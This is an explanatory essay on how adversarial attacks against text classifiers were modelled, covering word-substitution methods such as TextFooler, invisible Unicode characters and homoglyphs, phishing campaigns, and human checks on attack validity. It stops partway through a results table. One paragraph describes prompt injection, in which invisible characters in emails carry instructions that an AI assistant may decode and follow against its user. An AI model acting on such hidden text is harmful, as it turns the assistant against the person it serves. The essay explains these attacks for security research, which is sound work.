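# Why adversarial attacks on text models before 2022 lacked a convincing threat model

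## What a threat model is, and how the standard text attack worked

An adversarial attack on a text model alters a piece of writing so that a machine-learning system gives the wrong answer about it. Researchers published many such attacks between 2017 and 2021. Most changed a few words or characters in a review or a short sentence, and most targeted classifiers, which sort texts into a small number of categories. The researchers wanted the altered text to keep its meaning and the change to go unnoticed. When the classifier's answer changed anyway, the result looked like a security flaw.

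Critics objected that nobody outside a laboratory attacks a text classifier in this way. Spammers and people who dodge content moderation do alter text to get past filters, but the critics thought their goals and working conditions had little in common with those in the experiments. In computer security terms, the research lacked a convincing threat model, meaning a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do. A few years later, attacks on language models became central to adversarial machine learning, and by then the usual target was a public chatbot. Judging whether the critics were right about the earlier work, and whether chatbots explain the later change, requires understanding what a threat model is for.

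### What a threat model contains

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. If a classifier screens files for malware, for example, the attacker's goal is to have it label a malicious program harmless. Attackers may have no interest in causing the opposite mistake. Their capability is to change the program in any way that keeps it harmful. Their knowledge could range from a complete copy of the classifier to only the verdicts it returns.

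Carlini and colleagues argue for specifying a threat model because a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. This reason applies whether or not real criminals would attack the model. Suppose a team says only that its classifier is robust. If a critic finds an input that fools the classifier, the team can reply that it never meant inputs of that sort, so no experiment can contradict the claim. If the team instead allows every possible attack, the critic can refute the claim immediately by tampering with the model's stored parameters. The claim is meaningful only once the team has stated what the attacker may do.

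The same holds for claims about attacks. Xu, Zhong and colleagues pointed out in *Elephant in the Room* (2020) that if an attacker may change a review in any way, replacing "amazing" with "awful" will change a classifier's answer, as it should.

This is an argument for precision, but a threat model can be precise without describing a realistic attacker. Carlini and colleagues list three motives for studying defences: stopping an actual attacker, finding out how badly a system can fail in the worst case, and measuring how far machines still are from human abilities. They want a threat model in all three cases, but their checklist requires it to resemble a realistic adversary only when the motive is security.

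They also concede that the limit most image researchers placed on the attacker, a cap on the size of the change, does not match real threats well. Their defence of it is that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, were less convinced. In their experience most of the attackers who matter cannot make fine adjustments to a model's input, and nothing confines them to small adjustments either. (For text the first half of that objection is weaker, since anyone who submits a message controls every character of it. The second half applies in full.)

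### The attack on images that text researchers copied

To a classifier, an image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answer is, and training adjusts the model's parameters to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as

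$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. The perturbation $\delta$ is the change that the attacker adds to the image, and $S$ is the set of changes they may use. Mądry and colleagues chose $S$ to capture the idea that two images look alike to a person. In their experiments each pixel value could move by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, that is, $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$ for every $i$.

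An attacker can solve this approximately in one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed the gradient of the loss, which gives for every pixel value the direction in which a small change makes the loss rise. They then moved every value by $\epsilon$ in that direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

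In the demonstration on the image classifier GoogLeNet, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. The original and altered pictures look identical, but the model's label changed from panda to gibbon. Stronger versions of the attack take many small steps and move the image back into $S$ whenever a step takes it outside.

Such small changes work because there are many of them. If a model's score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, then shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the right direction moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, $m = 0.01$ and 150,000 inputs (roughly a colour image 224 pixels square), the score moves by 10.5, although no input has changed visibly.

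The cap on the size of the change also gives researchers a way to know the right answer for an altered image. As Carlini and colleagues note, the definition assumes that a small enough change never alters what the picture really shows. A researcher who accepts that assumption can keep the original image's label without asking anyone to check it.

### From pixels to words

Text has no direct equivalent of this attack. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues gave two reasons in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). The first is that words are discrete. No word lies 0.007 of the way from "good" to "bad", so an attacker has no gradient to follow from one word to the next. The second is that a reader who compares the original with the altered text can see every change. A twenty-word review has about twenty places to make a substitution, and each substitution replaces a whole word.

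Attackers can partly get around the first problem. A neural text classifier converts each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and an attacker with a copy of the model can compute a gradient for those numbers. But shifting the numbers along the gradient may produce an embedding that doesn't belong to any word. Xu and colleagues tested attacks that then substituted the nearest real word, and several of these attacks tended to produce gibberish.

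The second problem has an exception. Some characters from different alphabets look the same on a screen, such as the Latin and the Cyrillic "a", and swapping one for the other changes the text for the machine but not for the reader. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, which describes a software library of text attacks, mention such swaps among the available building blocks. Leaving lookalikes aside, two texts that differ are never truly indistinguishable, as the library's documentation page, TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, acknowledges. (NLP is natural language processing.)

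Researchers therefore put resemblance in the place of distance. Some settled for texts that look similar, with a typo or two. Others wanted texts that mean the same and read grammatically, and for these Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wrote the condition for success as

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \ge \epsilon$$

Here $F$ is the classifier, $X$ is the original text and $X_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered one. The symbol $\epsilon$ is now the minimum similarity allowed, rather than the maximum distance, as it was before. Sim uses another machine-learning model to turn each text into a vector, and the score is higher the closer the two vectors are in direction.

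A picture whose pixel values have barely changed still looks normal and still shows a panda, but changing one word in a sentence may make it ungrammatical or change its correct label. Xu and colleagues give the example of "good" becoming "tolerable" in a review. Text attacks therefore needed separate checks for meaning and grammar, and later studies asked human readers to judge whether those checks worked.

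### A word-substitution attack, step by step

Two tasks dominated the experiments. A sentiment classifier labels a text, often a review, as positive or negative. An entailment classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (a task also called natural language inference). A standard dataset for entailment comes from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Bowman and colleagues showed crowd workers photo captions and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the sentence "There are animals outdoors" follows, "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" does neither. The corpus has about 570,000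 such pairs and was built to test how well models represent meaning.

An attack on an entailment classifier usually changes only one of the two sentences. In an example from Alzantot and colleagues, the first sentence is about a runner in purple striving for the finish line, and the second is about a runner who wants to head for it. The model correctly classified the pair as entailment. When the attack replaced "runner" with "racer" in the second sentence, the model classified the pair as contradiction.

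Morris and colleagues break any text attack down into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of generating changes and a method of searching through them. Their example is a five-word film review, "Perfect performance by the actor", which a sentiment classifier rated positive with 99% confidence. The method of Jin and colleagues works as follows.

1. Rank the words by importance. The attacker deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened review and records how far the model's confidence in the original label drops. In symbols, the importance of a word $w$ is $I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$, where $F_Y$ is the confidence in label $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the review without $w$. If the deletion flips the label, the attacker adds the rise in confidence in the new label. Words such as "the" drop out of the list. Suppose that "Perfect" comes first.
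2. Propose substitutes. The attacker looks up as many as 50 words whose embeddings lie close to that of "perfect", using a set of embeddings designed for finding synonyms.
3. Filter them. Any candidate that is a different part of speech goes. The attacker puts each of the others into the review and discards it if the similarity score of the whole text falls below the floor.
4. Query the model, which means submitting each surviving version and noting the label and the confidence.
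5. Stop if the label flips. When several versions flip it, the attacker keeps the one most similar to the original. When none does, the attacker keeps the substitute that lowers the confidence most and returns to step 2 with the next word on the list. If the list runs out, the attack has failed.

In the example one substitution was enough. The classifier rated "Spotless performance by the actor" negative, with 100% confidence.

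Jin and colleagues ran the procedure on film reviews averaging 20 words. The target was BERT, a Google language model that they had trained to classify sentiment. The attack cut its accuracy from 86% to 11.5%, using 166 queries per review and changing about 17% of the words. Much of that effect came from the ranking in the first step. When they picked the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Removing the similarity filter from the full attack lowered accuracy further, to 6.2%, but the altered reviews drifted further from the originals.

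Papers often summarise such results as an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one. TextAttack gives the example of a character-altering attack run on 200 film reviews. The model had already misclassified 43 of them, and the attack succeeded on 128 of the remaining 157, a rate of 81.5%. An attack counts as successful if the altered text meets the attack's own constraints and flips the model's label, without any check by a human reader.

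Other attacks follow a similar plan but use different components. Of the 16 attacks that Morris and colleagues catalogued, 13 try to change a classifier's label, and 8 rank the words to decide where to make changes. Some of the rest use a different search method. Alzantot and colleagues, for instance, bred a population of altered texts over several generations and kept the ones that came closest to flipping the label.

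### What the attacker gets to see

The first step of the procedure depends on the model's confidence score, which its owner might never reveal. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can use its gradients to find the important words. With score-based access, the attacker can only submit texts and see the model's confidence in each label. With decision-based access, the attacker sees only the final decision, such as "positive" or "blocked".

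NIST (2025), the US standards institute, groups score-based and decision-based attacks together as black-box attacks. It regards these as the most practical attacks, because attackers use the same interfaces as ordinary customers. However, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists "black-box" among the terms that researchers had used for slightly different threat models.

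It matters a great deal to a word-substitution attack whether the attacker sees scores or only verdicts. Deleting one word from a review seldom flips the verdict, so an attacker who sees only verdicts can't rank most of the words by importance and needs another method. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) demonstrated one on images in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack starts from an input that already gets the wrong verdict, however distorted it is, and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping the verdict wrong. This works, but it takes many more queries than an attack that uses scores. Brendel and colleagues thought the effort worthwhile because real applications rarely give out confidence scores. Xu and colleagues made the same point about Jin and colleagues' method, which needs the scores.

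White-box access seems even less realistic, but there is a good reason to assume it when testing defences. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, security engineers assume that an attacker will learn how a system works, because a defence that withstands someone who knows everything will also withstand someone who knows less. A successful white-box attack, however, shows that a damaging input exists, not that an outsider could find it by querying the model or by attacking a similar model and trying the same text on the real one.

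Alzantot et al. and Jin et al. each include a section headed "Threat model". Each section describes what the attacker knows about the classifier and can learn by querying it. Both papers present the goal of flipping a label, and the requirement that the altered text stay similar to the original, elsewhere as features of the method. Neither section identifies anyone who would want a classifier to mislabel a film review.

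### Five questions to put to an attack

Papers like these were precise enough for others to repeat and compare, but they left open whether the attacker they assumed exists. Evtimov and colleagues start threat modelling by asking who might want to abuse a system, what they can do, how they might do it and how large the overall risk is. They would also weigh what an attacker stands to gain against the resources the attack requires. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) treat it as a warning sign if the attacker could achieve the same goal more easily another way. These considerations lead to five questions. A bad answer to any of them weakens the claim that an attack matters for security, though the attack may still be useful for worst-case testing or for comparing machines with people.

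1. Does someone want this outcome? The answer is not always obvious even for famous examples. Carlini and colleagues remark that papers often repeat the scenario of an attacker who makes a self-driving car misread a road sign, and that such an attacker may have little financial reason to do it.
2. Does anyone run such a system, and can an outsider reach it with the assumed access? An attack that needs confidence scores and 166 queries works only on a service that shows its scores and keeps answering. Evtimov and colleagues recommend that systems stop responding after several suspicious inputs.
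3. Does a real attacker face the limits that the researchers imposed? The author of a malicious program has to keep it working. Nothing obliges them to keep it similar to an earlier version.
4. Is there no easier route to the same goal? In the deployed systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, they judged much cruder attacks to be more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against.
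5. Does success do harm? A wrong label hurts nobody until a person or another program acts on it, so the answer depends on what the label is for.

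## Whether a real attacker needs the change to go unnoticed

Gilmer and colleagues looked in 2018 for a real attacker who needs a change to go unnoticed, and did not find one.

They wrote mainly about images and defences. They criticised more than fifty papers that offered protection against small changes to a model's input and presented this as a gain in security. They exempted earlier research on spam, malware and network intrusion. One of the exempted spam papers also limits how much the attacker may change, but it gives a realistic reason for the limit. So the criticism doesn't automatically apply to attacks on text classifiers. For text, much depends on who reads the altered message and what that person wants.

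### Five sets of limits on an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by whether they can choose the input they start from, and by what must remain true of the result.

| Limit | Starting input | What the result must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | Nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The content survives, however visible the change | A pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
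| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | A person takes it for a real input | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and its guards |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It delivers a certain kind of content, or still works | Email spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The person pirating the boxing match has to get the stream past software that compares it with the copyrighted broadcast. The viewers haven't paid and are on the attacker's side, so they will put up with cropping, a large border or a recording of a television screen as long as they can follow the fight. Someone who posts compromising pictures of a former partner can also alter the pictures visibly as long as they still clearly show that person, but the viewers in this case are neutral.

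In the disguise example, a site has banned a group of people whose faces are in a database. The guards don't know the faces, but they watch for odd behaviour and for anyone who covers up. Any disguise will do if it looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. It doesn't have to resemble the intruder, because the guards have no picture to compare it with. An indistinguishable perturbation has to look the same as a particular original, while a non-suspicious input only has to look normal. Readers of a text are usually in the guards' position, because they see the altered version without the original.

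### The argument against imperceptibility

In the standard experiment, the attacker receives a random input from a dataset and may change it only slightly. This description is accurate for images, although Gilmer and colleagues argue that a cap on pixel changes is a poor measure of what people notice, because shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible yet counts as a large change. The description fits text less well, since the method of Jin and colleagues replaced about one word in six.

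Researchers who say their work improves security should restrict the attacker only in ways that real circumstances do. Someone could accept this standard and still defend small changes as a practice problem. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique and had helped introduce the one-step attack on images, argued roughly this in a footnote, calling such work useful basic research that may matter for security later. According to Gilmer and colleagues, researchers originally hoped that limiting the size of the change would make results easy to evaluate, and that solutions to this problem would carry over to harder ones.

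They tested that hope on the best available defence for a standard collection of handwritten digits, which no one had broken under the usual limit on changes to the image. They changed only the background pixels, as visibly as they liked. The digits stayed legible, but the model failed on all of them. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked. It took a median of six queries and required no knowledge of the model. This was a quick exercise on one small dataset, but five years later Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, reached the same conclusion about the whole field. Researchers had started with artificially constrained attackers in the hope of working up to realistic ones, and after a decade they had not done so.

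The central premise is that no real attacker needs the change to go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues went through the examples that other researchers had offered and reported that they were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". This doesn't prove that no such case exists, and they said that one might still emerge.

The best-known example was the altered stop sign. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction could craft a subtle pattern that makes a car's vision system misread the sign, but this takes expertise and may fail on the actual car. They could also cover the sign with a bag or a picture of a different sign, or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs already blow over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs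 anyway.

Another proposal was to alter a licence plate subtly so that a speed camera misreads it. But a person may review the photograph, and a driver who gets the ticket by mistake can contest it in court. A clear spray that makes the plate overexpose in photographs stops both the camera and the reviewer from reading it. A cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger sum is also vulnerable to human review, because a bank teller who looks at the image will see the true amount.

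In each of these cases, a subtle change fools only the machine. A person who checks the input sees what is really there, so the attack fails, and if nobody checks it, the attacker has no reason to be subtle. This argument works when the attacker wants to fool both the human and the machine about the same thing. It doesn't cover an attacker who wants the human to see exactly what is there and only the machine to miss it.

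Within a few months, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, found an attacker who needs the change to go unnoticed. Some ad blockers identify ads by their appearance. Website owners and advertising networks have money at stake and want their ads to reach the user. They also have white-box access, because the blocker runs in the user's browser and anyone can download it and take it apart. Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to ads and to the logos that mark them as ads, and defeated all seven detectors they tried. They replied directly to the critique, calling the small-change threat model "entirely appropriate" for ad blocking.

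Their reply also answers another of the critics' points. Gilmer and colleagues had observed that an attacker can often skip the perturbation and submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. They called this the test set attack, and any model with a non-zero error rate is vulnerable to it. But it only helps an attacker who doesn't care which input gets through, and an advertising network can't keep trying new ads until one gets past the blocker.

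Ad blocking shows that an attacker can have a fixed input and a good reason to keep changes subtle, but it is less clear that the altered ad must be indistinguishable from the original. The user never sees the original, so a faint graininess would do little harm. Tramèr and colleagues argue for subtlety because publishers don't want to spoil the user's visit. That is a strong preference, which makes small changes sensible to study here, but it is not a strict requirement.

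### Who reads the text, and on whose side

Text filters usually stand between a writer and a reader, so the writer is often in the ad network's position, wanting the reader to get the message and the filter to miss it. How much the writer can distort the message depends on the reader. A willing reader wants the message and will decipher it. A victim has to mistake it for something else, and any oddity may give it away. A bystander has no stake in it but can report it. A human moderator is looking for the very material the writer is trying to get through.

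Hiding the change from a human moderator usually achieves nothing, because the attack preserves the message. A moderator who opens the post will find the threat or insult and remove it, however it is spelled. The writer's aim is to keep the automatic filter from sending the post to a moderator. Bystanders can still report it, but they too are likely to object more to what it says than to its spelling.

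In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) describe a user who wants to offend somebody on a social network without the network's filter detecting the post and suspending the account. The writer doesn't need to deceive the victim, who only has to understand the insult. Pajola and Conti therefore treat readability as the main constraint on text attacks, and they cite research in which people coped well with digits in place of letters, as in "R34D1NG W0RD5". *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that replacing letters with similar but visibly different ones substantially hurt the performance of several language models and affected human readers mildly or not at all. A writer who can make such substitutions doesn't need them to go unnoticed. The writer can also choose their words freely, which makes them a content-constrained attacker.

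The sender of a spam advertisement needs recipients to understand the offer and find it credible enough to click. Strange spelling may put some of them off, so a tidy message has some value. But spammers write their own messages from scratch, and Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier research on spammers who deliberately misspelled the words that filters check for. Those spammers evidently accepted visible errors to get their messages delivered.

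A phishing email has to fool its reader, so the attacker has a real reason to keep it looking normal. Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) describes emails that imitated notices from its own products. In one, the link text "Keep current Password" contained invisible characters between its letters, which broke up the words for a filter but not for the recipient. Other senders inserted letters with a font size of zero. In a July 2021 campaign that posed as a voicemail notice, this left awkward gaps that a sharp-eyed recipient could have spotted, but the attackers sent it anyway. The victim has no original to compare the email with, so the email has to be non-suspicious, which it can be even with a small blemish.

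A fake review works only if shoppers take it for an honest one, so crude tricks are useless. Pajola and Conti give the example of a music review in which someone has put so many stray letters into the word "hate" that nobody can read it. But a writer of fake reviews doesn't need any particular wording. If a site rejects one text, they can write another that says something similar. They need naturalness, meaning that readers take the text for ordinary human writing, and they gain nothing from similarity to an earlier draft. The film-review experiments are the closest in subject to this case, but they imposed the wrong requirement for it by demanding similarity to the original text.

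**Some attacks hide instructions from the human reader.** Many people now use AI assistants to read web pages, documents and emails for them. An attacker can put instructions in these texts that direct the assistant to act against its user's interests. Microsoft (2026) explains one way to hide them from the user. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains a largely disused set of invisible characters that mirror the ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks. An attacker can write whole sentences in them. The user sees an ordinary email, but the assistant may decode the hidden sentences and act on them. This version of the attack depends on concealment, because a user who saw the instructions could step in. But it has little in common with word substitution, because the hidden text can be any length and carries a new message instead of preserving the original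 one.

Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, describes a related trick against programmers, in which control characters in source code change the order in which the code appears on the screen. A reviewer sees a harmless program, but the compiler, which translates the stored text into a working program, produces one that does something else. The reviewer's job is to stop bad code, so an attacker who wants to get past the review has to hide the change. Boucher demonstrated the problem in a dozen programming languages, and the disclosure led to patches for dozens of compilers, code editors and code repositories.

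### Characters that change the text only for the machine

Hidden instructions and reordered code both depend on a difference between the text on the screen and the text in the computer's memory. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used the same difference to attack language models, including classifiers. They described theirs as the first imperceptible attacks on modern language models, and said every earlier method had left visible marks.

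A computer stores text as a sequence of Unicode numbers. Software turns the numbers into shapes to display the text. A model splits the sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that it has a representation for, before classifying the text. An attacker can change the stored sequence in four ways that leave the displayed text the same or nearly the same.

- **Invisible characters.** Some characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen. An attacker can put one in the middle of a word.
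- **Homoglyphs.** This is the technical name for lookalike characters. When Boucher and colleagues replaced the first "a" in "paypal" with its Cyrillic double, Google Translate rendered the name in Russian as the word for "dad".
- **Reorderings.** Unicode has control characters for mixing scripts that run left to right, such as English, with scripts that run right to left, such as Arabic. An attacker can store letters backwards and have the screen put them right. In one example, a person saw a request to send money to account 1234, and the French translation named account 4321.
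- **Deletions.** An attacker can add a letter followed by a backspace character. The letter disappears from the display but stays in the stored text. This is harder to use in practice, because most systems drop the deleted letter when somebody copies and pastes the text.

The damage happens when the model looks up its tokens. Pajola and Conti give the example of "I hate this album" with invisible characters inserted into "hate". A word-based model doesn't have the altered word in its vocabulary, so depending on its design, it either replaces the word with a placeholder or drops it and classifies "I this album". A letter-based model that discards unknown characters recovers the original sentence, so the attack does nothing. In their experiments with tweets, one word-based classifier labelled 7% of the negative tweets positive before the attack and 38% afterwards. For a letter-based classifier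 that discarded unknown characters, the figure went from 5% to 4%.

Boucher and colleagues also searched for the most damaging places to make the changes. Their method starts with 32 random placements, combines them to make new ones, and keeps the most damaging, for up to ten rounds. It needs no access to the model's parameters. In one example, a few deletion sequences cut a classifier's toxicity rating for "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%. In another, an entailment classifier's confidence that two sentences contradicted each other fell from 99.8% to 0.3%. When they used five changes to make an entailment classifier output a label they had chosen, they succeeded up to 80.0% of the time with access to its confidence scores and up to 79.6% with access only to its labels. An attacker who sees only the labels therefore does almost as well as one who sees the scores, unlike an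 attacker using the word-substitution method of Jin and colleagues.

The results were uneven, though. Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier or on the sentiment classifier that Boucher and colleagues tested, probably because the software that prepares text for those models removes them. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions cut the performance of IBM's classifier by as much as 75%. Pajola and Conti found 11 of 12 commercial language services vulnerable to invisible characters, but the toxicity filters held up relatively well. When they put one invisible character into each negative word of hateful tweets, the median score from Google's filter fell only from 0.95 to 0.84, so a filter that blocks everything above 0.8 would still have stopped a typical tweet.

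Removing the hidden characters before classifying the text defeats most of these attacks. A more thorough defense is to turn the text into an image and give the model what character-recognition software reads from it. When Boucher and colleagues tried this on a translation model, it stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It also lowered a standard measure of translation quality by 6.2% on unaltered text, because the recognition software makes mistakes. Homoglyphs are the hardest to deal with, since someone has to decide which of Unicode's roughly 144,000 characters count as lookalikes.

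### Who would want such characters

Boucher and colleagues name several possible attackers, including a government that wants a campaign inciting violence against a minority to stay online, on a platform whose moderators don't speak the country's language. The moderators depend on machine translation and automatic toxicity scores, and hidden characters can disrupt both. This attacker is plausible, but it isn't clear that the change has to be invisible. Moderators who can't read the language are unlikely to notice odd spellings, and the intended audience only has to understand the posts. Invisible characters would keep the propaganda looking professional, which is useful but probably not necessary.

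A better example is a dishonest company that wants the specialist search engines used by stock analysts to miss bad news in its financial filings. It can't misspell "bankruptcy", because investors and regulators also read the filing and would ask why. It also can't replace the passage with a harmless one if the law obliges it to report the facts. The company needs the words on the page to stay exactly as they are while the search engine fails to find them, and human readers would act against it if they noticed anything. This is about as close as a text attacker can come to needing indistinguishability.

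Other papers describe similar cases. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applies the method to documents that automatic fact-checking systems use as evidence, so that the system is less likely to retrieve a page that still looks the same to a person. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used hidden encodings to control which results Google and Bing return for particular queries. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) uses homoglyphs as a trigger for a model that someone has tampered with, so that people who inspect the text will not see the trigger.

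These are demonstrations by researchers. Phishers are the ones known to use invisible characters on a large scale, and they began well before *Bad Characters* was published. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that researchers caught attackers using zero-width characters against Microsoft's email filters in 2018, and that the general practice is far older. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible characters and homoglyphs also survive delivery as real text messages and look the same on Android phones and iPhones.

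The best-documented case is a phishing campaign about business loans. Microsoft reports that from 9 February 2026 the campaign put an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding", and that at its height it sent between 1 and 2.37 million such messages on a weekday. The senders stopped using the technique on a large scale after about three months. They found it useful enough to try on millions of emails, but they could manage without it, since the campaign had been running before they adopted it and continued after they dropped it.

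The characters may not have helped much. Microsoft says that parts of its filter that didn't depend on spotting them, such as checks on the reputation of the sender and the links, flagged over 99% of the messages. Microsoft sells the filter, and the figure doesn't cover other companies' filters. Characters of this kind are invisible to people but may be extremely conspicuous to a program that checks for them, because they are so rare in ordinary email that their presence is itself a warning sign. The main legitimate use Microsoft's analysts found was in the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales. Cisco Talos, a security research group, also found hidden content far more often in spam and other email threats than in legitimate mail.

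Gilmer and colleagues themselves conceded that a less noticeable attack may give the attacker better deniability, or may work for longer before someone discovers it. Both advantages are real, but they depend on who is looking. Invisible characters can delay a complaint from a recipient, but they did not delay Microsoft's analysts, who were already searching for them for a different reason and saw the number of matches jump from about 21,000 to over 1.3 million in a day. A writer who has put a zero-width space into every slur will also find it harder to deny intent than one who has made a typing error.

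### Which attackers the premise fits

Whether an attacker needs the change to go unnoticed depends on whether a human reader would act on noticing it and whether the attacker could use a different text instead. For hate posts and most spam, the reader's vigilance matters little and the attacker is free to choose the wording, so the change doesn't need to go unnoticed. Phishers and writers of fake reviews do have to worry about the reader, but they can write whatever they like, so their text only has to look normal. The requirement fully applies to attackers who must show a particular text to readers who would object to any tampering, such as the company with the awkward filing or the programmer who has to get malicious code through a review. People who hide instructions for an AI assistant need concealment just as much, but they are concealing added text.

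Even when an attacker does need the change to go unnoticed, that gives little support to the word-substitution attacks that most of the research was refining. The company can't replace its words with synonyms, and a synonym is visible anyway. Invisible characters and homoglyphs suit the company much better, and they are no less effective. When Boucher and colleagues compared their attacks with five earlier ones on an entailment classifier, ten hidden changes did about as much damage as the older methods.

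One advantage of word substitution over hidden characters is that it leaves nothing for a character check to find. That would matter to a student who hands in an essay written by a chatbot, because the teacher will read it and may also run it through a detector of machine-written text. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024) tests such detectors against homoglyphs, hidden formatting characters and deliberate typing errors. A detector that strips out strange characters would undo some of these edits, and a teacher would see the typing errors, but an apt synonym would survive both. The same applies to writers who want to stay anonymous and fear that software will recognise their style. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) studies homoglyphs for this purpose. Both kinds of writer have a text they want to keep and need it to read naturally, so they resemble the attacker in the word-substitution papers more closely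 than a spammer does, although they have no reason to change whether a model classifies a film review as positive.

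## Whether readers still found the same meaning in the altered texts

A student who swaps words to get an essay past a detector gains nothing if the essay stops making sense. Researchers who developed word-substitution attacks claimed that the altered texts would still make sense. Jin and colleagues presented their attack, TextFooler, as preserving the meaning, the grammar and the label a person would give. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2019 survey, sets much the same standard for practical attacks, and adds that few of the attacks it covers were designed to keep the correct answer the same.

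Attack success rates also depend on preserving the text's meaning, because a classifier's new answer is a mistake only if the correct answer has stayed the same. An attack is therefore valid if human readers still find the meaning or label it was supposed to preserve.

### The early checks

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered film reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. In one example, "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot", which is still clearly negative. The volunteers also compared 100 altered reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues took this as a sign that the difference was small, but that is a generous reading of a score so close to the middle of the scale. The result for labels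 is stronger, but a long negative review can lose a lot of its detail without becoming positive.

This was a large study for its time. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) reviewed the papers behind 15 attacks. Three had no human evaluation, and eight relied on between two and six people. Jin and colleagues had used two people.

### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

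Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, thought that the wording of earlier surveys had made the attacks look better than they were. When a survey asks how similar two texts are, people tend to call them similar if they share most of their words, even if the other words change the meaning. Morris and colleagues highlighted the changes and asked crowd workers how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each combination of attack method and dataset, they collected ten answers on each of 100 successful adversarial examples.

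Readers rated whether they agreed that the altered texts kept the original meaning, with 3 for "not sure" and 4 for "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed. In one failure, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake.

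An automatic grammar checker found that 38% of the altered texts contained more errors than the originals. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 texts, for example, the number of plural words after "a" rose from 20 to 294. Crowd workers shown a shuffled mix of real and altered sentences from film reviews judged 57% of the altered sentences to be computer-altered, but also 18.6% of the real ones.

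### How the thresholds were set, and what they cost the attacks

Both attacks already had filters meant to preserve meaning, so those filters must have been too lenient. Morris and colleagues used human judgments to set stricter ones in two stages.

Morris and colleagues first set a similarity threshold for single words. Crowd workers saw pairs of words and rated whether replacing the first with the second would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence. Morris and colleagues grouped the pairs by the similarity of their embeddings, where the maximum is 1, and chose a minimum of 0.9, whereas TextFooler had allowed anything above 0.5. They then used this word threshold to generate altered texts at five minimum similarities for the whole passage, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had workers rate 100 texts at each level. At 0.98, the workers agreed, on average, that the meaning had survived. (The passage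 threshold isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's, because Morris and colleagues used a different model to compute the similarity.) They also added a grammar checker.

They then reran TextFooler against BERT with these filters in place.

| Dataset | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
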